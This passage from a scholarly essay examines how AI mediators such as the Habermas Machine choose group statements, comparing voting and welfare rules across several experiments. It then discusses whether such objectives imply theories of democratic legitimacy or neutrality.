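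Bakker and colleagues tested this with people in 2022, using a system now several generations old. For groups of four or five UK residents, the system chose among sixteen candidate statements by the average, product, or minimum of the members' predicted agreement. Participants rated the chosen statements from 1 to 7.

The researchers scored the statements on all three measures, this time using the participants' real ratings. No rule came out ahead on its own measure, although the statement with the best predicted average should have had the best real average, and the worst-off rule's statement should have had the highest minimum rating. Of the nine comparisons (three pairs of rules on three measures), only one was statistically significant, and it was the opposite of what was expected: the rule that maximizes the average did better for the most dissatisfied person than the worst-off rule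 did. One such result among nine comparisons is not very surprising, so the experiment is probably best read as finding no difference.

Bakker and colleagues suspect that statements with a high average rating tend to please the strongest dissenter too. In one of their examples, three of four participants opposed a ban on smoking in the home and the fourth wanted to ban smoking everywhere. The full system, selecting by the average, wrote that a ban should cover public places but not the home, and the four rated this 5, 7, 3 and 7. A single statement from the same generator, with no selection, called for a ban in homes with children and got 4, 6, 2 and 4. All four preferred the first statement, even the one who wanted the strictest ban. When everyone prefers the same statement, selecting by the average, the product, the lowest rating or a majority vote gives the same result.

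The groups also had less to disagree about than a divided society does. In the main evaluation, everybody was on the same side of the question in about half of the rounds. On topics unlike those in the training data, the figure was 63%. If five people agree on the answer, different rules can only favor different wordings of it. The researchers had removed questions they thought likely to draw extremist views, and they suggest that their sample, from a single online platform, was rather homogeneous.

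The candidates may also have been too similar. The generator sampled each token from only the most probable options, which together made up 80% of the probability, and this cuts off unusual continuations. It received the opinions in a different order each time to add variety, but sixteen texts that one model writes from the same five paragraphs may well include nothing as one-sided as S1 or S5.

Another possibility is that the predictor was not accurate enough to reveal a difference between the rules. The researchers dropped tied ratings from the training data and, according to an appendix, also dropped every pair of statements that a participant had rated only one point apart. The predictor therefore learned from clear preferences but then had to rank sixteen texts that probably differed much less. Prediction errors partly cancel out in an average, so they hurt the worst-off rule more. This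 could explain why selecting by the average served the strongest dissenter at least as well.

If the participants were too alike, the choice of rule could still matter a great deal in a citizens' assembly on abortion. If the candidate statements were too alike, it would start to matter with a more varied generator. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, and it was also not very sensitive. Without any selection, the same generator produced a unanimously supported statement in 31.9% of the rounds where participants started on different sides, about nine points fewer than with selection by the average. The gap between two ways of selecting is presumably smaller than that, and hard to detect without a large sample. The researchers also discarded the ratings of about three in ten participants, who had rated the same statements inconsistently, so the lowest rating left in the data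 may not have been the lowest in the group.

More importantly, the experiment compared the statements' ratings but not their texts, and its win rates exclude ties, so we can't tell how often two rules chose different statements that people liked equally well. For example, a call for stricter enforcement and a call for lower speed limits might both have average ratings of 5.5, but a council would act differently on each.

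### Minority influence under a majoritarian rule

The Habermas Machine selects statements by a majoritarian rule, but by Tessler and colleagues' measure, minorities had roughly proportional influence at first and more than proportional influence after the critiques.

The measure relies on text embeddings, which give texts with similar content similar vectors. As Chooi and colleagues describe the analysis, a regression looks for the mixture of the members' opinions that best predicts the winning statement:

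v(statement) ≈ w_1 × v(opinion 1) + … + w_n × v(opinion n).

The weights w of the people on the minority side show how much that side contributed. If one person in a group of five dissents, a weight of 0.2 for her opinion is proportional, and 0.3 is more than her share.

However, a text can resemble an opinion without agreeing with it. Suppose a group statement says that 16-year-olds may be easily led but should have the vote anyway. It repeats the dissenter's argument and rejects her conclusion, and an embedding may still place it close to what she wrote. The weights therefore partly measure whether a statement mentions the minority's concerns. Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect for a different reason, which is that common ground often involves new ideas and framings that no mixture of the original opinions contains. The analysis also sorts people by their initial answer to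 one question, so somebody who agrees with the majority for unusual reasons counts as part of it. (In a separate analysis, the researchers checked whether bias in the statements had an unfair effect on people's beliefs, and found no statistical relationship.)

A 2022 experiment by Bakker and colleagues gives some support that doesn't depend on embeddings. They sometimes had their system write from only three or four of a group's five opinions, without telling the participants. The people left out agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale than the others did (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), though they rated the quality of the writing about the same. Changing the welfare function, by contrast, made no reliable difference.

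Both findings fit the view that minorities get much of their influence from the generator. If every candidate statement includes some concession to the dissenter, the majority's favorite does too. Critiques probably strengthen this effect, because the people who like the first winner least have the most to say against it. But the Schulze method does not guarantee a concession, so if the generator wrote only what most members wanted to hear, the winning statement would include nothing for the minority.

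### Simulated voters and the veto core

Chooi and colleagues measured how often common voting rules pick statements that a coalition could block under a proportional veto. They simulated the voters with 100 personas modeled on the US census. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote a statement on a political topic for each persona, then ranked all 100 statements from each persona's point of view. The researchers applied every rule to a random 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements to select one statement. They did this 40 times for each of six topics.

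They scored each choice against the full set of 100 voters and 100 statements. The score is the smallest margin ε that puts the statement in the veto core, so lower is better. A score of 0 means no coalition can block the statement, while a score of 5 percentage points means some coalition can block it until the bar for blocking rises by that much. They also tested GPT models that wrote a new common-ground statement instead of choosing one of the 20.

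| Method | Abortion | Average of the five other topics | Abortion, conservative voters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto-based rule | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Borda count | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Schulze method | 1.1 | 0.4 | – |
| Plurality | 8.7 | 2.3 | – |
| Random statement | 6.1 | 0.9 | 17.5 |
| Model told only the topic | 1.0 | 1.0 | 27.8 |
| Model given the 20 statements | 0.6 | 1.5 | 23.1 |
| Model given statements and rankings | 0.3 | 0.6 | 19.8 |
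| Model given descriptions of the voters | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10.7 |

(Scores are averages in percentage points. The Borda count gives a statement one point for every statement that a voter ranks below it.)

The veto-based rule wins easily, as expected, because the test measures the property the rule is designed to achieve. Plurality does worse than random choice on all six topics. With 20 statements to choose from, a statement can win with a few first-place rankings even if everyone else dislikes it.

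The Schulze method performs better than its critics might expect. Its scores are about ten times those of the veto-based rule, as Chooi and colleagues stress, but even on abortion they average only about one percentage point. The Schulze method is harshest when a majority shares a favorite, as cluster A does. When 100 voters have scattered views, a compromise probably wins most head-to-head contests. Chooi and colleagues also write that the language models did better than the Schulze method. Their own averages support this on abortion, but on four of the other five topics the Schulze method scored better than all four versions of the model.

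Outside abortion, a random statement is on average about one point from the core, which left little for a good rule to improve on. Perhaps people agree that much about policing or the environment, but simulated people may also resemble one another more than real people do. On HABERMOLT, the platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, Low and colleagues compared opinions that agents wrote on their own with opinions written after an interview with the user on the topic. The agents' own opinions were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649 on a measure where identical texts score 1. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 such opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from interviews, and the users may have differed in other ways. Still, if GPT-5 mini's personas converge in the same way, the simulations understate how much the choice of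 rule would matter to real voters.

The last column of the table shows the results when all the voters were conservatives. On abortion, three of the four versions of the model did worse than a random statement. Chooi and colleagues had expected poor results for such a group, because developers train these models to suit the general population. Showing the model how the voters ranked the statements helped somewhat, and describing the voters helped more, but even then its score was far above that of the veto-based rule. The drop in performance was much smaller on other topics. On trust in institutions, the model that had read descriptions of the voters came closer to the core with conservatives than with a mixed group.

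Chooi and colleagues found the same order among the voting rules, with the Borda count best and plurality worst, in real data from PrefLib, a public collection of preference data. Their results for the language models come only from simulations.

### Applying the rule to every token

Blair and Larson produce a single statement by applying the worst-off rule at every token. Their most successful method, beam search, extends each of four unfinished statements with several possible next tokens, scores the results by how well they suit the least satisfied person, and keeps the best four. They represent each person with a copy of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, prompted with that person's written opinion.

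The score is based on perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a model to guess. If p_i(t) is the probability that person i's model gives to the t-th token of a statement with L tokens, then

perplexity for i = exp(−[log p_i(1) + … + log p_i(L)] / L).

A perplexity of 3 means the text was about as hard to predict as if the model had chosen among three equally likely tokens at each step. The statement's overall score is the highest perplexity for any person, and lower is better.

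On three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, beam search averaged 2.9, while writing four complete statements and keeping the best averaged 6.4. A version of the Habermas Machine that ran on Llama averaged 9.7. The original machine's statements averaged 15.7, but Blair and Larson note that a different model wrote them, which may explain the high figure. The most useful comparison is between beam search and the best of four statements, because both used the same model and the same worst-off rule. The gap between them therefore comes from applying the rule at every token instead of to four finished statements.

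However, no participant rated any of these statements. Beam search also minimizes the quantity that the test measures, so it was likely to score best. A text can also be easy to guess because it is a platitude. Blair and Larson checked whether the probabilities track people's opinions, using ratings that 42 people had given to statements about abortion. The correlation grew as the model read more of each person's opinion, but Blair and Larson describe it as "somewhat low" even with the full text.

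In a second experiment, Blair and Larson compared rules using a toy language with 81 possible texts and simulated people whose preferences they could make weaker or stronger. With no preferences, nobody has a reason to object to any rule. As preferences grew stronger, coalitions could gain more by rejecting the text with the highest total utility, but no coalition could improve on the lottery that maximizes the product of expected utilities. This is what we would expect if Bakker and colleagues found no difference because their participants were too alike, although a toy language is weak evidence about people.

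### Same rule, different candidates

Low and colleagues' comparison of ten methods lets us vary either the rule or the candidates while keeping the other fixed. They gave two language models a user's profile and opinion and asked whether a method's statement represented that user better than a standard statement generated by a single request. The table shows the share of consistent verdicts that favored the method's statement.

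| Who wrote the candidates | Selection rule | Judge: GPT-5.4 mini | Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The users' agents | Schulze | 62% | 93% |
| The users' agents | Bradley–Terry | 57% | 88% |
| One model, aiming for variety | Bradley–Terry | 24% | 36% |
| Agents, each close to its user's own opinion | Bradley–Terry | 20% | 37% |

The Bradley–Terry selection rule fits a score for each statement to the agents' rankings and picks the statement with the highest score. Replacing the Schulze method with Bradley–Terry lowers the result by five percentage points, while keeping Bradley–Terry and replacing the candidate statements lowers it by 33 to 52. The two rules are similar, since both favor statements that win many paired comparisons, and a veto or a worst-off rule might have changed the result more. The agents on the platform had also written and ranked their statements over several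 weeks, which may have given them an advantage. Even so, a difference this large is hard to attribute to the selection rule.

Low and colleagues also had a model write a statement in a single request that told it to be specific. Given the same profiles and opinions, GPT-5.4 mini judged that this statement represented users better than the standard one in only 26% of cases, while Claude Haiku 4.5 judged that it did in 87%. A mediator that used one of these judges to predict agreement could therefore reject a statement it would have chosen with the other, even with the same rule and candidates. A larger model is not necessarily a better predictor. Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine's small, dated predictor, trained on participants' preferences, did better than a large state-of-the-art model without such training.

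### Where the normative choices are made

The selection rule can make a difference only if people disagree, the generator writes statements that suit different sides, and the predictor can identify who prefers which. The group of 100 meets all three conditions because the example stipulates the statements and the ratings. In the 2022 experiment, each condition is doubtful. Even when the rule makes little difference, developers have made normative choices elsewhere in the system. Low and colleagues' standard request to a model, for instance, is for the position that the majority would actively endorse, which is a majoritarian objective without any voting rule. If a developer replaced the Schulze method with a proportional veto but gave the generator this instruction, the result would probably be sixteen versions of the majority's view, and a minority could veto only the versions it disliked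 most.

How developers arrange a system can matter as much as the wording of a request. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten. The mediator would look for common ground at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. If it followed the majority at every level, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of the 1,000, could determine the result. In a single vote, those 216 could lose to the other 784, yet organizers could truthfully describe both procedures as majority rule.

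A published selection rule is therefore weak evidence of how a mediator treats a minority, and developers need to test the complete system. Of the experiments here that compare rules, only Bakker and colleagues' had people rate the statements, and its groups were small and often agreed from the start. The Habermas Machine's data are public, so researchers could apply other rules to its participants' actual rankings and see how often the winner changes. This would remove the predictor from the comparison, but people ranked only a few statements, each of which had already won a simulated Schulze election. A better experiment would recruit people known to be divided, show them candidates as different as S1 and S5, and collect their ratings before applying any rule.

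## Whether an objective amounts to a theory of legitimacy

Suppose a town council treats the group of 100 as a sample of its residents, runs a mediator that picks S1, and publishes S1 as the town's position. Nobody on the council has read any political philosophy. They may have taken sides in a philosophical dispute all the same, according to this argument:

1. The participants' opinions do not determine the group statement.
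2. A mediator therefore needs a rule for choosing one.
3. Rules differ over whose disagreement the chosen statement may override.
4. Anyone who offers the statement as the group's position claims that it has standing for the whole group, including the people who disagree with it.
5. So using a rule commits its user to a view of when a collective position is legitimate.

Each step sounds plausible, but most of them need qualifying, and the qualifications weaken the conclusion.

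### Groups that agree, and mediators without a standard

Opinions sometimes do settle a group's position. If all 100 people want lower speed limits near schools and nothing else, the mediator can only choose how to phrase this. The argument is therefore about divided groups, where even complete information about opinions may leave the choice open. We know how everyone in the group of 100 rates every candidate, but S1, S2 and S3 could each still reasonably be said to represent them.

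A mediator always needs a rule in the sense of a procedure for turning a set of opinions into a text, but it can work without a chosen standard for that text to meet. For example, a developer could ask a language model for a group statement and publish the first answer. Because of its training, the model probably produces some kinds of statement more than others. If even the developer doesn't know which kinds, it is hard to say what view of legitimacy a council adopts by using it. A council that drew a statement from a hat would be in a clearer position, because it could defend the draw as giving every statement an equal chance. The rest of the argument therefore works best for mediators that apply a known standard, as the Habermas Machine does.

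### Describing a group without speaking for it

Unlike the worst-off rule, the Schulze method can choose a statement that cluster C rejects outright even when everyone finds another candidate tolerable. Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between their rules in practice, but the argument depends on what a rule permits. Similarly, a contract that lets an employer dismiss staff without notice differs from one that doesn't, even in a year when nobody is dismissed.

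A mediator could avoid overriding anyone by only describing the group. It could report that 55 people favor S1, 30 favor S4 and 15 favor S5. The report might be wrong, but nobody would have to accept a position they reject. Polis works partly in this way, and Low and colleagues describe it as surfacing "the geometry of disagreement" instead of distilling a single statement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a system whose first layer only maps opinion. It recommends a clustering method that builds a tree in which broad camps divide into narrower ones, so readers can look at coarse or fine divisions and nobody has to fix the number of clusters in advance.

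Someone still has to decide what a map shows first. If a map merges clusters B and C, it accurately shows a majority of 55 and an opposition of 45, but its readers would not know that C has its own objections.

The maps that language models draw may also be inaccurate. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, cite an attempt to use such models to summarize public comments to a US government agency, in which the models often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. They also cite evidence that models summarize frequent points well but tend to miss rare, important ones. In a public consultation, a rare point might be a warning from the few people whom a policy would seriously harm. They add that any summary is likely to help one side of a dispute more than the other, so the side it hurts will have a reason to reject it if its accuracy is in doubt.

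People can correct an inaccurate map by checking it against the original comments, but they can't decide that way whether the town's position should be S1 or S3. Drawing a map requires a view about which features of a set of opinions are important, but not about who may be overridden, so the argument doesn't apply to a purely descriptive map. However, an organizer who puts Polis's five highest-ranked comments in a press release as "what the town wants" is no longer just describing opinion. If the council makes a decision after reading the map, it needs its own rule for deciding who loses.

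### The draft-only defense

Tessler and colleagues (2026) present the Habermas Machine's statements as proposals and do not intend the system to produce binding policies on its own. They use "common ground" in a modest sense from linguistics, to mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. On this view, the participants' approval gives a statement its legitimacy, and the selection rule only helps find statements worth voting on.

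In the Camp David talks of 1978, for example, American mediators wrote one draft after another of an agreement between Egypt and Israel and asked each side for criticisms. They needed good judgment about what both sides could accept, but they didn't need a theory of why the agreement would be binding, because the two governments made it binding by signing it.

But Egypt and Israel could each have refused to sign. A member of cluster C has no such power if the town adopts its statement by majority vote. In the last step of the Habermas Machine experiments, participants chose between the first winning statement and the revised one. A participant who disliked both could give them low ratings, but she had no option to reject both in the vote.

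Participants also vote only on statements that have already won a simulated election. According to Chooi and colleagues, there are four such statements. Suppose the generator writes versions of S1 to S5 for the group of 100 in every batch. The Schulze method picks a version of S1 each time, so the participants receive four versions of S1 and their vote decides only the wording. Lazar and Manuali similarly argue that people might approve a slate from Fish and colleagues even though they would have preferred another slate they were not shown. They add that 16% of participants saw a significant divergence between their view and the statement they got, but this overstates the divergence, since only one person rated the match below "well".

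A developer could reply that parties also select the candidates in an election, and we still think elections can confer legitimacy. The comparison is fair, but in most democracies people who dislike all the candidates can nominate another. A mediator could similarly let participants put their own statements on the ballot next to the machine's. Participants' critiques are only a partial substitute, because a simulated election also filters the revised statements.

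The wording of the statements also makes it harder to defend them as only drafts. Tessler and colleagues say that the machine's statements express shared values in the first-person plural, as in "We believe ABC". Outsiders will naturally read such a text as the group's position, whatever the developers call it. The defense is convincing when people can refuse the text or replace it with their own. Otherwise, the organizers have to justify the preselection rule as well as the vote.

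### Presupposing a view without holding one

The council in the example may have used the Schulze method simply because it came with the software. Developers also choose rules partly for convenience. Does a choice made for these reasons commit anyone to a view of legitimacy?

Whether an objective amounts to a theory of legitimacy depends on what we mean by commitment to a theory. A person holds a theory if she believes it and would defend it. She presupposes a claim if her action is justified only when the claim is true. A woman who asks a tenant for rent presupposes that the house is hers to let, even if she has never thought about property law. Someone can also do what a theory recommends without presupposing any of it. For example, a shopkeeper may close on Sundays, as a strict Sabbatarian would advise, only because trade is slow.

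A researcher who runs the Schulze method on old data to find which statement wins is like the shopkeeper. She does what a supporter of majority rule might do, but she doesn't ask anyone to accept the result. The council is more like the landlady, because it publishes S1 as the town's position and expects the members of C to put up with it. This is justified only if winning under the Schulze method, in these circumstances, gives them a good enough reason to do so. The council presupposes that it does, even if nobody there has considered the question. The argument therefore shows that people who present a mediator's output as a group's position presuppose something about legitimacy, but not that they hold a theory of it.

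Training objectives also presuppose much less than a theory of legitimacy. Majority rule has several defenses, from equal respect to the greater chance that a majority is right, and a council can rely on it without choosing among them. A full theory would also cover who belongs to the group, which questions it may decide, and which rights no decision may violate, and an objective covers none of these. Calling an objective an implicit theory of legitimacy is therefore an exaggeration, although it does rely on a claim that is true according to some theories and false according to others.

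Ordinary ballots rely on such claims too. Palomo Hernández compares the modern ballot box with the kleroterion, a device that ancient Athenians used to select officials by lot. People expected the kleroterion to encourage virtue and concern for the common good, and they expect the ballot box to reveal the will of the community. If every device for making collective decisions embeds values, the argument isn't specific to AI mediators, though it may still be true. A town that elects its mayor by plurality also owes the losers a justification, and debates about electoral reform are often about whether it has a good one. People are less likely to start such a debate about an AI mediator, because they see a fluent text instead of a vote count.

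Zaghouani's proposal acknowledges this about its own objective. It scores a statement s by

α · Endorse(s) + β · Coverage(s) + γ · Diversity(s) − δ · Erasure(s).

Endorsement is predicted agreement. Coverage measures how closely the statement resembles what people in each cluster wrote, diversity does the same for minority clusters, and erasure measures how much the statement omits important critiques. Zaghouani writes that the four weights "encode normative assumptions". Suppose one statement scores 0.9 on endorsement and 0.5 on coverage, and another scores 0.7 and 0.8. With weights of 0.7 on endorsement and 0.3 on coverage, the first statement wins by 0.78 to 0.73. With equal weights of 0.5, the second wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The definitions also involve choices. Coverage can count clusters equally or in proportion to their size, which corresponds to the disagreement between bridging and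 proportional objectives. A cluster automatically counts as a minority if it is smaller than the median cluster. In the group of 100, this includes C but not B, whose 30 members would count as a minority only if somebody flagged them as underrepresented.

### The developers' position

Tessler and colleagues say that their architecture can adapt to different notions of fairness, and that which principles of fairness are essential is beyond the scope of their paper. This is reasonable for people who build a tool. Someone who publishes software has not yet told any group what its position is, so the presupposition belongs mainly to whoever uses the software to do that.

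However, the paper does take some position on fairness. It counts the first statements as fair because they gave each side weight in proportion to its size. It also says that the generator's candidates should ideally reflect the distribution of majority and minority opinion. Proportionality is a defensible standard, but a supporter of bridging, who wants clusters to count equally, could call the same results unfair. Organizers who keep the default settings will also get the Schulze method, whether or not they have thought about it.

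### What the losers can check

The council presupposes that the members of C have a good enough reason to accept S1. Lazar and Manuali doubt that a language model's verdict can give people such a reason, even if the rule it follows is a good one. They judge uses of language models in politics by six democratic values:

- Equality: everyone with a say has equal standing.
- Authorization: citizens control those who use power on their behalf and can hold them to account.
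- Participation: taking part in politics is itself part of a good life.
- Conciliation: people with opposing interests find compromises, and losers have reasons to accept defeat.
- Transformation: people change their preferences by engaging with one another.
- Collective intelligence: the group makes better decisions by drawing on what its members know.

Their main worry about using models to combine opinions is conciliation, which means getting the losing side to accept the result. Anyone can understand a majority vote, so people who watched the vote and lost have a strong reason to accept it, though a weaker one if they always lose. If a language model interprets everyone's opinions and writes a consensus statement, the losers cannot inspect how it reached that statement or reproduce the result. They also cannot rule out that the model was biased or that somebody manipulated it with hidden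 instructions.

The Habermas Machine is less opaque than this description suggests. Anyone who has the predicted rankings can repeat the Schulze count and get the same winner. If organizers also show participants their predicted ballots, as Tessler and colleagues suggest, each person can check whether hers is right. But she can't find out why the generator wrote nothing closer to her view. The members of C might therefore accept majority rule in general and still have a good reason to reject this result, so a defense of an objective doesn't automatically extend to a machine that pursues it through predictions.

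Lazar and Manuali also doubt that we can learn much about real politics from the experiments. Participants, like jurors, calmly discussed questions that mostly did not affect them directly, and almost any method might look good under those conditions. They suspect that in a bitter dispute, people would quickly sort the generated statements by party. They also question whether democracies are short of proposals. A statement that wins more approval than anything participants wrote may be a real advance, or it may be vague enough to hide their disagreement.

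Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions and use them in the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information and argue with each other. Models could help people who struggle with the national language, or rank social media posts in less polarizing ways. They also welcome online deliberation, as long as it isn't presented as settling disagreements. People who used a mediator this way would not be claiming that it speaks for those who disagree, so they would not presuppose anything about when such a claim is legitimate. But Lazar and Manuali admit that there is no sharp line between the informal and formal spheres. A statement from an online forum could appear in a council paper a month later as the view of local residents.

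### Agreement as the aim

Majority rule, averaging, the worst-off rule and bridging combine people's agreement in different ways, but all rest on the assumption, also open to dispute, that a good statement is one people agree with.

Palomo Hernández argues that the developers of the Habermas Machine mistakenly treat efficiency, fairness and scalability as neutral standards for judging deliberation. The machine is quick and cheap, for example, partly because it leaves out whole phases of deliberation and asks people only to write opinions and evaluate statements. He calls its standard of fairness utilitarian because, he says, it selects the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. That is true of the 2022 system, but the Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which takes no averages. His underlying objection still applies to both systems. They take people's preferences as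 given and search for a text that satisfies them, whereas he thinks deliberation should help people work out what their preferences ought to be.

Participants in the experiments changed their minds. Palomo Hernández replies that they never met, so they cannot have persuaded one another by arguing, and he attributes the change to the machine's statements. The experiments give him some support, because opinions did not converge in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. A more charitable explanation is also that a well-organized statement may convey other people's reasons better than five separate paragraphs do.

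He also criticizes how the developers chose the questions. They wrote some examples, had a language model generate more, and removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. One example was whether to "further" increase taxes on corporations, wording that may suggest these taxes are already high. The examples included one about horoscopes and, he implies, none about regulating large technology companies. This criticism of the experiments is fair, but he acknowledges that participants could use the machine to discuss questions they had chosen themselves.

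His main criticism is that the machine makes agreement necessary. He argues that the process cannot end with the discovery that people's positions are irreconcilable, and that the machine has failed if it produces no agreement. This confuses a statement with an agreement. The machine always produces a statement, but many groups were still divided afterwards, and a statement can describe that division. His criticism applies better to the group agreement score, which does not reward a statement for describing a conflict well.

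According to Palomo Hernández, the machine's name also misrepresents Habermas, who called consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article. Habermas thinks that people in a discussion should be open to reaching agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their positions, but he does not require them to reach it. The outcome is fallible, and people may later challenge both the outcome and the procedure that led to it. Palomo Hernández thinks that the machine treats its results as final. Nothing in its design prevents a group from reopening a question later, though, so finality depends more on the institution that uses it. He is right, however, that participants cannot challenge the voting rule from within the process.

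The machine also falls short of Habermas's (1998) principle that a norm is valid only if everyone it concerns could agree to it as participants in a practical discourse. A prediction that five people will endorse a text doesn't show whether others whom the text concerns would agree to it, or what the five would accept after a real discussion. In the same passage, Habermas criticizes Kant for assuming that one person can imagine everyone else's situation, and insists that people must test a norm from their own perspectives. An agreement predictor is open to a similar criticism, because a single model estimates, from one paragraph of text, what each participant would accept. The participants' own ratings and votes partly make up for this.

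Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also starts from Habermas and is more welcoming of AI. He thinks AI can benefit deliberation, but that a generator of consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity, and the kind of rationality implicit in the machine. He relates these problems to people's practical autonomy. The nature of an agreement matters for legitimacy, and ratings, like the votes in Polis, don't record people's reasons for endorsing a text.

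In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that maximizing agreement turns deliberation into language optimization. He points out that deliberative theorists have moved from Habermas's focus on rational consensus toward models that emphasize pluralism and conflict. He also criticizes the experiments for not measuring whether participants came to respect or understand their opponents. Without these measurements, we cannot tell whether the machine eased the tensions in a group or only found wording that avoided them. Tessler and colleagues accept that digital mediation may be worse than meetings at building trust and empathy, but reply that anonymity may make people more honest and that we don't yet know whether a good proposal needs those social bonds.

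### Adversaries who stay adversaries

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe goes further and rejects consensus as the aim of democratic politics. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?* (1999), she argues that conflict and power are permanent features of politics, and that democracy's task is to turn enemies, who want to destroy each other, into adversaries, who fight over ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She calls this relationship agonism. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require. They may compromise, but Mouffe regards a compromise as a pause in the conflict. In her view, any consensus reflects who holds power at the time and always excludes somebody.

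Her view reverses some of the earlier judgments about the group of 100. S3 looked attractive because everyone rates it 6, but nobody ranks it first, and if the town publishes it as "our" position, readers will not learn that A and C want incompatible things. S1 leaves 45 people on the losing side, but if the town also publishes the vote, everyone can see who lost and that the losers may try again. An agonist might therefore prefer an open majority decision to a text that everybody can tolerate.

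Mouffe doesn't offer a rule for choosing statements, and a town with adversaries on its council still has to set a speed limit. Her theory is more useful as a guide to what a mediator might do before the decision. The mediator could draft several versions of each side's strongest case and select the one that side considers most accurate. This objective would still use endorsement, but people would endorse an account of their own position, and the text could succeed without bringing the sides closer together.

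Her position also includes some consensus, since adversaries have to share certain principles and recognize each other as legitimate. Tessler and colleagues cite her when they suggest that a mediator could point out legitimate differences that the whole group recognizes. She would probably ask who decides which differences are legitimate, because she considers this itself a political question.

### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

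John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer recommend meta-consensus in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), meaning that people agree about the nature of their dispute without agreeing on how to resolve it. In a debate about speed limits, people who care most about safety might accept that journey times are a legitimate concern. Each side might find the other's factual beliefs credible, such as how many accidents a lower limit would prevent. They might also agree on which limits are worth considering and how these relate to one another.

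Agreement of the last kind can solve the problem of circular majorities. Suppose the statements X, Y and Z from the earlier example propose speed limits of 20, 30 and 40 miles per hour. As before, 40 people rank them X, Y, Z, 35 rank them Y, Z, X, and 25 rank them Z, X, Y, so every statement loses to another. The 25 want a limit of 40 but would rather have 20 than 30. If they come to see the question as one of how fast cars should go, they will probably rank 30 second. Y then beats X by 60 to 40 and Z by 75 to 25, although nobody's first choice has changed. The economist Duncan Black showed that at least one option never loses a head-to-head vote if everyone agrees on how to arrange the options along a line and each person likes options less the further they are from her favorite.

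The 25 may have had a good reason for their original ranking. Perhaps the plan for a limit of 30 includes speed bumps, and they dislike those more than driving slowly. A mediator that persuaded them to see the dispute as only about speed would remove the circle by suppressing their objection. Agreement about which options are worth considering can do similar harm by excluding a proposal that few people yet take seriously.

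Tessler and colleagues also mention meta-consensus, but they use the term for people accepting an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, even if they disagree with its content. This is agreement about the procedure, whereas Dryzek and Niemeyer are concerned with agreement about the dispute. The Tessler paper comes closer to Dryzek and Niemeyer's sense when it suggests that a mediator could write "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" as an agenda for later discussion. Zaghouani would require something similar, with every candidate statement covering the major clusters, including at least one minority critique, and containing a "tension" line that names an unresolved conflict of values. Zaghouani's design is a blueprint for others to test, so we don't yet know whether participants would accept such statements or find them useful.

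To make a mediator aim for meta-consensus, developers would have to retrain the agreement predictor to estimate whether a person considers a text a fair account of the dispute. They would also need a rule for people who reject the account. If 85 people say the dispute is about speed and 15 say it is about who has to live next to the main road, someone has to decide whether the 15 can block the description, get a line of their own in it, or are outvoted.

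## Whether any objective can be impartial

Organizers who have to decide whether 15 people can block a text that 85 accept might hope for an impartial rule, one that would settle the matter without taking anybody's side. Palomo Hernández thinks this is the wrong thing to look for. In his view, political theorists should study which idea of the socially desirable the Habermas Machine's design contains, not whether the machine is neutral. But a critic who calls every rule partial and a developer who calls hers fair may simply mean different things. An article called *Liberal Neutrality* complains that most political philosophers know whether they are for or against neutrality, although there is a good deal of confusion about what it is. At least five meanings matter for AI mediators:

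- Equal treatment of persons and options: the rule would work the same way if people, or statements, traded places.
- Neutrality of effect: the rule leaves no view better or worse off than its rivals.
- Neutrality of aim or justification: people adopt the rule for reasons that don't favor any of the views in dispute.
- Neutrality of treatment: the rule gives rival views equal help, whatever becomes of them afterwards.
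- Perceived impartiality: people believe that the rule, or the text it selects, is unbiased.

Philosophers developed the three kinds of neutrality while debating whether a government may favor some ways of life over others. A mediator uses its rule to choose between statements, so these kinds of neutrality apply to the rule only by analogy.

### Trading places

Treating persons and options equally means satisfying two conditions from May's theorem, anonymity for persons and neutrality for options. The Schulze method, the average, the product and the worst-off rule all satisfy both, yet these four rules pick three different statements in the group of 100. Bridging between identity groups, however, violates anonymity, and a proportional veto violates neutrality if the generator writes some statements more often than others.

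A small case shows how little the two conditions exclude. Three people vote between two options, and a rule has to give a result (either option or a tie) for each of the eight possible combinations of votes. There are 3^8, or 6,561, such rules. Anonymity makes the result depend only on how many votes the first option gets, from zero to three, which leaves 3^4, or 81. Neutrality makes the result for zero votes the reverse of the result for three, and the result for one the reverse of the result for two, which leaves nine. One of these always declares a tie. Another always picks the option that most people voted against, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions as a far-fetched example. May's requirement that a rule respond positively to votes eliminates every rule except majority rule, but the reason for it is that a vote for an option should count in that option's favor, which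 has little to do with impartiality.

Dong and colleagues prove a similar result for rules that decide which options a group consents to. They require anonymity, equal treatment of options that everyone values equally, and a verdict on each option that does not depend on the others. They also require that an extra approval never hurts an option. The only rules that meet all four conditions accept every option whose approval reaches a fixed share of the group. But the conditions don't determine the share, and Dong and colleagues say that 90% may suit some settings and 40% others.

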